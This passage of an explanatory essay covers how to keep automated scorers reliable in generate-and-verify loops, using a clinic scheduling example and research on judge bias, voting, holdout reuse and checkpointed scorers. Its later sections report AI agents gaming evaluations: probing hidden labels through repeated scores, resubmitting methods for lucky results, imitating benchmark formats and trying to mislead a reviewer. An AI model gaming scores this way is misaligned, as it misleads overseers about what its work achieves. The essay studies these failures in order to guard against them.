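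The researchers also tried to correct the bias on answers that people had labelled. They measured it as the rate at which the judge wrongly preferred its student minus the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other model. This gap was 17.8 points before any correction. Changing the prompt (18.3) and paraphrasing (18.7) didn't reduce it, despite the earlier success with rewriting, and asking for reasoning lowered it only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's verdicts with a separate set of labelled answers lowered it to 7.3.

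### When more judges make the result worse

A majority vote among several judges can correct a mistake that only one of them makes, but it reinforces a mistake that most of them share. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of Iyengar's eight model judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge's verdict with the majority of nine such verdicts raised the share of right answers that passed from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%.

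Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-pass and false-pass rates with one vote, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates with a majority of k votes. Iyengar proves that voting lowers precision exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Suppose 30% of the clinic's plans are good. Half of the bad plans look convincing and pass any one vote with probability 0.75, while the other half pass with probability 0.05. Of the good plans, 70% are clearly written and pass with probability 0.95. The other 30% look unusual and pass with probability 0.4. The results below assume that the votes on any one plan are random draws with these probabilities.

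| Votes per plan | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 40% | 46% |
| 3 | 80% | 43% | 45% |
| 9 | 78% | 48% | 41% |
| Very many | 70% | 50% | 38% |

With enough votes, every convincing bad plan passes and every unusual good plan fails. Requiring unanimity works much better here, raising precision to 56% with three judges and 83% with nine, although more than half the good plans then fail. That may be worthwhile if the loop can keep generating plans. But unanimity can't stop a bad plan that every judge is certain to pass.

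Majority voting sometimes helps. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, taking nine votes cut the pass rate for wrong answers by a quarter. It raised the loop's success rate by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. The clinic therefore has to check whether most of its judges wrongly approve the same plans.

A similar failure appears when models vote on the answers themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the paper attributes the failure to these shared errors. Unequal ability may also have contributed, since ten weak models can outvote five strong ones when all votes count equally.

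Adding a second generator can also help less than expected. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of a Llama and a Gemma model. Mixing the two raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been unrelated.

### Combining scorers by their estimated accuracy

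The best evidence for using many scorers comes from Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026). Weaver combined up to 33 reward models and model judges. It converts their scores to pass or fail, discards the least useful scorers, estimates how accurate the others are, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

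Weaver estimates these accuracies with very few labels. If two scorers have true-pass rates t₁ and t₂ and false-pass rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors are unrelated, then

chance that both pass a candidate = p × t₁ × t₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

Weaver computes the left side from the scorers' verdicts and estimates p from a small labelled sample, typically five to ten questions. With enough pairs of scorers, it can find the error rates that best fit the observed agreement.

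Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, its first answer was right 68.4% of the time and its most common answer 72.2%. Picking the answer with the highest unweighted average score from ten leading reward models gave 69.1%, while Weaver reached 87.7%. A perfect scorer would have reached 91.9%.

The equation also shows that Weaver can mistake agreement for accuracy when scorers share a bias. If several scorers all overrate review meetings, for example, they will agree more often than unrelated scorers would. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added scorer brought a smaller gain than the last, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Adding scorers still improved results by up to 8.5% over the best single scorer.

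A scorer that does well on one set of questions may not do well on another. In Iyengar's analysis, the combined scorer Weaver did worse than a single judge on science questions. In their own paper on Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on a smaller selection of such questions from 42.9% to 72.1%. The two analyses used answers from different Llama models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither analysis tested plans. A clinic with thirty judged plans also could not reliably estimate weights for 33 scorers from those judgments alone.

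### A test with two generators and two scorers

The clinic can measure shared errors by using models from two families, A and B, each as both generator and scorer. Both generators write plans for the same problems, and both scorers rate every plan in a new session, because a shared conversation can inflate scores. People then label the plans blind, or the clinic uses actual outcomes where it has them. A third model shouldn't supply the labels because it may miss the same faults, and model judges tend to find too few false passes.

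The next table shows invented false-pass rates from such a test.

| | Bad plans from generator A | Bad plans from generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 40% | 20% |
| Scorer B | 25% | 30% |

Scorer A passes twice as many of generator A's bad plans as of generator B's. This could be favouritism, or generator A may simply write more convincing bad plans. Scorer B is from a different family than generator A, so its pass rate gives a separate measure of how convincing those plans are. Scorer A's pass rate is 15 points higher than scorer B's on generator A's bad plans and 10 points lower on generator B's. The 25-point difference between these gaps indicates that scorers are more lenient towards their own family.

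If the two scorers' verdicts are unrelated, the 95% margin on that difference is about ±25 points with 50 bad plans from each generator, and about ±12 with 200. A small clinic could therefore detect only a large effect. If the scorers give numerical scores, the clinic should also set a separate threshold for each generator, as Iyengar did with the reward models.

The test can also show whether a second scorer is worth adding. If the two scorers' errors on generator A's bad plans were unrelated, 40% × 25% = 10% of those plans would pass both. Suppose 22% actually do. Requiring a plan to pass both scorers would then cut false passes from 40% to 22%, which is useful but well short of the cut to 10% expected from unrelated errors. The clinic should read the plans in that 22% and look for a common fault, which a program or a specific question might catch.

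The clinic would probably use scorer B for generator A, provided B also passes enough good plans. However, a weak scorer from another model family could miss more mistakes than a strong scorer from the generator's own family. Chen and colleagues found that models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

The results apply only to the models tested, because error rates from one model family, or a correction that worked for it, may be wrong for another. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a statistical method for estimating scorers' error rates underestimated the false-pass rate by 16 to 31 points in all eight Qwen setups. For Llama-3-8B, it estimated the false-pass rate accurately, but its estimate of how often the scorer rejected good answers was about 53 points too low.

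### What human judges share with models

Human scorers aren't independent of the generator either. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, so a generator may have learned what readers like, including confident wording and a tidy structure. In their study of model similarity, Goel and colleagues cite research in which human annotators, like model judges, sometimes preferred longer answers, and evidence that recruiters favour candidates with skills like their own. The experts who overrated AI research ideas before anyone carried them out were fooled by plans that sounded promising, and a model judge could have made the same mistake.

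The clinic can check for this by having someone write two versions of several plans, one short and plain and the other long and polished, with exactly the same steps. The receptionist rates one version of each plan and a colleague rates the other. They alternate who gets the long version, so that a difference between the two people doesn't look like an effect of length. The scorer rates both versions in separate sessions. If the people and the scorer all rate the long versions higher, their agreement on a polished plan is weak evidence that it will work.

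The clinic can also add the receptionist to the crossed test as a third scorer, if it has outcomes for enough plans. Suppose the scorer passes 40% of the plans that later failed and she passes 30%. If their errors are unrelated, 12% get past both. If the scorer also passes every failed plan that she passes, 30% get past both, and using the scorer as well as her catches no additional bad plans. With the budget, the rota and last month's record of missed appointments, she could check claims that she and the scorer might otherwise both accept because they are well written.

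## Keeping the scorer reliable while the search runs

The receptionist's blind verdicts on forty plans give the clinic a fair estimate of its scorer's error rates. Suppose the manager then changes the generator's prompt, checks which new plans the receptionist passes, and repeats this ten times. The final prompt may suit the task better, but it will also suit her tastes and oversights. Her approval is then weaker evidence than it was at the start, because the manager used it to choose the prompt.

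Overfitting can happen even if the only feedback is yes or no. Suppose someone guesses by coin toss which of 100 old plans worked. He fills in 100 sheets of guesses, learns only whether each sheet got at least half right, and keeps the 54 or so that did. If he then predicts each result by majority vote among those sheets, he will get about 70 of the 100 right, but on new plans he would still get only about half right. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this trick to attack the leaderboards of machine-learning contests. With k submissions and n test cases, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n).

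A scorer can become unreliable even when nobody intends to attack it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. Because the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the variables, accuracy on that set no longer showed that they were worthless.

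The form of the feedback matters because it determines how many different histories the generator could respond to. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, and the generator could write a different plan after each. If any plan fixed in advance has at most a 0.1% chance of a misleading result on the held-out data, the bound for the plan written after ten verdicts is 1,024 × 0.1%, which exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. But if the loop stops at the first pass and the generator gets no other information, each draft can only follow a run of failures, so the chance of a misleading pass within ten drafts is at most 10 × 0.1% = 1%. This bound no longer holds if the generator sees even one written comment on a failed draft.

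### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reveals as little as possible about the held-out data. If the clinic had records of many mornings, it could split them at random into two sets and use its waiting-room simulation to work out how each plan would have done on each morning. The loop could score plans freely on the first set, but only Thresholdout would be allowed to read the second, held-out set.

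1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget of disagreements, such as five.
2. For each new plan, compute the average result on both sets.
3. If the averages differ by less than the threshold, plus or minus a little random noise, return the average from the loop's own set. The generator then learns only that the two sets agree.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out average with some noise added, and subtract one from the budget.
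5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the plan's true average. For m plans and a budget of B, the number of held-out records must be of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The number of plans appears only inside a logarithm, so the algorithm can check a great many plans as long as few of them overfit.

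But the constants hidden by "of the order of" are very large. For 100 plans, five disagreements, an error of at most 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 7 million held-out mornings. If the clinic had fixed all 100 plans in advance, an ordinary test would need about 415 mornings. Dwork and colleagues say their theoretical settings aren't meant for direct use. In their experiment they used looser settings with 10,000 held-out examples, and the algorithm still prevented the false 63%. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the variables contained real information.

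### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm gives away even less, because it reports only the best result so far:

1. Score the new plan on the held-out data.
2. If it beats the current best by more than a set margin, report its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin, and make it the new best.
3. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

The table applies both algorithms to five invented plans. Its figures are the percentage of mornings with an average wait under 40 minutes. The reusable holdout's threshold is 4 points (ignoring its noise), and the Ladder's margin is 5 points.

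| Plan | Loop mornings | Held-out mornings | Reusable holdout returns | Ladder returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 60 |
| 2 | 66 | 64 | 66 | 60 |
| 3 | 74 | 63 | 64 (budget falls to 4) | 60 |
| 4 | 73 | 71 | 73 | 70 |
| 5 | 80 | 72 | 71 (budget falls to 3) | 70 |

Plan 3 gained eight points on the mornings available to the loop and lost one on the others. The reusable holdout corrects the plan's score, while the Ladder's output shows no effect from the plan.

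The Ladder's reported best score can rise only about 1/margin times, so few sequences of reported scores are possible, however many plans the generator submits. With k submissions and n held-out cases, its error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log(k)/n). With 100 plans and a margin of 5 points, their theorem requires about 40,000 held-out mornings to keep the total error within 10 points with 95% confidence. A clinic open 250 days a year will never have that many, so it can use the Ladder's rule, but the guarantee won't apply.

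A second version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data. It compares the new plan with the best one so far case by case and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. Suppose that on 100 held-out mornings the best plan saves an average of 7.0 minutes, the new one saves 7.6, and the morning-by-morning difference between them has a standard deviation of 8 minutes. The standard error is 8/√100 = 0.8 minutes, which is more than the 0.6-minute improvement, so the Ladder keeps reporting 7.0. A plan that saved 8.1 minutes would replace the best one. Blum and Hardt call this significance test a heuristic, because earlier answers may have shaped the new plan and the test doesn't allow for the number of plans tried.

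They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle contest, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and found no statistically significant difference from the original rankings. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest rankings. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

Parallel searches weaken the protection if each search has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the held-out data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts. A clinic that runs five loops should therefore send the plans from all five through one Ladder.

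Both algorithms protect only against overfitting to chance features of the held-out records. A simulation that ignores late patients will overrate the same plans on both sets of mornings, so the reusable holdout will detect no disagreement between the sets, and the Ladder will record a new best score. The same problem arises with a held-out judge that shares the scorer's bias toward review meetings. More records would not help in either case, but a morning's trial with real patients might.

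### Test sets that survived heavy use

In practice, reused test sets have often stayed more reliable than this theory suggests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the best models on the old sets were still the best on the new ones, and each point gained on an old set corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. The paper attributes the fall to slightly harder images rather than repeated testing.

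*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public rankings, which contestants could see while they worked, with final rankings from data used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting across 120 Kaggle contests.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests as one explanation that competing models make similar predictions. Testing a model that makes nearly the same mistakes as the last one reveals little new about the test set. The paper also cites Blum and Hardt's suggestion that analysts who only check whether they have beaten the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

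Some of this should carry over to a plan search, since drafts from one generator also resemble each other. But contestants received only a number, and a score out of 100 has just 101 possible values, while a fifty-word comment can describe exactly what raises the judge's scores. The contests also used large test sets with mostly correct labels, so sampling error was the main thing to exploit. A model judge also has consistent biases, which a search can exploit no matter how many cases the judge scores. The essay and translation experiments, in which scores rose without matching human judgment, are closer to a loop with written feedback than any Kaggle contest.

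Automated searchers can also use a test set more aggressively than people do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes nine agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score, which measured how much of the gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong one their method had closed, with 1 meaning all of it. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

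The agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. A Ladder with a margin of one point would not have reported such a change on a test set of 1,000 cases, where one answer is worth 0.1 points. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, data used to choose between methods.

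They therefore tried some of the ideas elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. In Anthropic's production training, one of the agents' best-performing ideas gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also passed a test on harder or different problems, so a new test set doesn't expose a shortcut if the same shortcut works there.

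### Replacing the scorer at checkpoints

If the clinic corrects a fault in the scorer during a search, scores from before and after the correction can't be compared. A plan that got 8 from the old scorer may be worse than one that got 7 from the new one.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a solution called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents edit their own code and the scorers improve along with them. The scorers stay frozen between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the current scorer competes with challengers on a fixed set of real examples with known answers, called the anchor. If there is a tie, the current scorer stays.

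If a challenger wins, the system erases every score the old scorer gave and rates the candidates again. In a control run that kept the old scores, the new scorer barely changed the ranking. When the clinic switches to a new scorer, it needs to rerate the manager's plan as well as the drafts, because the old benchmark score no longer applies.

Rating everything again takes computing time, so the gaps between checkpoints double. In a search of 1,000 evaluations, the checkpoints come after evaluations 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Even if the system replaces the scorer at every checkpoint, it repeats at most about 1,000 evaluations. Replacing the scorer after every evaluation could require about 500,000 repeats.

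Iacob and colleagues tested the method on writing scientific papers. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from their writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer developed against a fixed scorer with a similar search budget. One of the four reviewers came from their own system, but the advantage doesn't depend on it: without that reviewer, the average acceptance rates are 42.0% and 25.7%. No person judged the papers. On mathematical proofs the gains were narrow, and a hand-built system still produced more fully correct proofs. Iacob and colleagues describe the results as early and the searches as short.

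Their method of hardening the reviewer would suit a plan search. Their reviewers had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones. At a checkpoint, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and rewards the new reviewer for catching them. The clinic could likewise collect plans that the scorer passed but the receptionist rejected, and require the next scorer to reject them. The set would also need to include good plans, because otherwise a scorer that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

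The anchor is a held-out set that the search uses repeatedly. Iacob and colleagues rank scorers by a cautious lower estimate of their accuracy, which penalises a challenger that has judged only a few examples. If two scorers have judged equally many, the one with more right answers ranks higher, even if the difference is a single example. With forty labelled plans, the clinic should require a larger margin and set aside some further plans that are never used to choose a scorer.

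### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report a long automated search with several layers of held-out tests. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would remove unwanted behaviours from small open models. The ten behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each run of a candidate method took about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

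For each behaviour the agents worked to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The combined score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall. Methods also had to pass checks of general ability. The agents never saw test examples or learned which other benchmark the researchers had held back.

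The top-scoring method improved results on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the winner. For an independent test, they used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios, talks to the trained model for several turns and rates its behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every behaviour and conversation length, and the gains also appeared on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and graded the audits, so no person or unrelated model confirmed these ratings.

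The agents overfitted when they optimised a single benchmark. One team optimised only one test of resistance to planted instructions and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related tests, its method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, but on a fourth test it closed 69.4%. A researcher who had held back only the fourth test would have concluded that the method worked generally. In a larger experiment on disguised harmful requests, three teams each improved their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not optimised was close to zero.

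Even with several benchmarks, a higher score stopped being a reliable sign of a better method. The researchers ranked the methods by combined score and, for each of two behaviours, audited four of them. A lower audit rating means safer behaviour.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Following planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
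| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the audited gain came in the lower half of the ranking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that four methods are too few to tell whether the gain stops or only slows, and that small models may have had no room to improve further.

The search also exploited the leeway in the ability checks. The winning methods followed detailed instructions less well for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the check had too few examples to reject a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. In a separate run on a larger model, the highest-scoring rejected method scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6 and only just passed the same check. Similarly, a clinic that caps a plan's budget should expect the winning plans to fall just under the cap and omit any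 doubtful costs.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, though it may have missed others. In 26 of the flagged cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Most of the others imitated the benchmark's format in the training data, tried to mislead the reviewer, or did both. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its behaviour, but none of the flagged methods became a reported winner.

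In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The agents in this experiment optimised the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audits in the main study, where nobody had used Petri to choose a method.

### What to log and when to stop

The clinic can keep a similar record in a spreadsheet. It should save every plan with its score, the version of the scorer and prompt that produced it, its length, and whether the plan was new or a resubmission. At each checkpoint, the receptionist judges a few plans blind, and her comments stay out of the generator's prompt. The log might look like this, with scores in minutes saved:

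| Tries so far | Loop score | Receptionist's estimate | Gap | Words in plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 400 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 450 |
| 40 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 700 |
| 80 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 1,100 |

A gap is normal, because selection alone makes winning scores too high. A growing gap is a warning but not yet a reason to stop, since the plans may still be improving. In this log the receptionist's estimate stops rising after 20 tries, while the score keeps rising and the plans more than double in length. The clinic should write its stopping rules before the search starts:

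- Stop at the maximum number of tries, counting parallel runs and resubmissions.
- Stop if the held-out estimate fails to improve by more than its standard error at two checkpoints in a row, and go back to the last version that did improve. If the standard error here is 0.5 minutes, the search stops at 80 tries and returns the version from 20.
- If plans grow by half between checkpoints, have someone cut the latest one to its earlier length without removing any steps, and score it again. If the score falls, the scorer is rewarding length.
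- Pause at the first pass that exploits the scorer. Correct the fault, rate all the surviving plans again, and only then continue.

The clinic uses the receptionist's estimates to decide which version of the plan to keep, so it needs another judge or a trial to evaluate the final plan. The alignment researchers needed Petri for the same reason.

The log should mark passes that exploit the scorer separately, because how the clinic counts them can change the success rate. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed honestly, 20 pass by exploiting the scorer and 50 fail. The success rate is 30% if the exploits count as failures, 37.5% if the clinic leaves them out, and 50% if they count as successes. Leaving them out assumes that the generator would otherwise have succeeded on those attempts as often as on the rest, but it may exploit the scorer mostly on tasks it can't do. The clinic should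 count exploits as failures when deciding whether a loop produces usable plans, and report their number alongside the success rate.

All these records and rules assume that the generator has no way to read or change the scorer, its test cases or the log.
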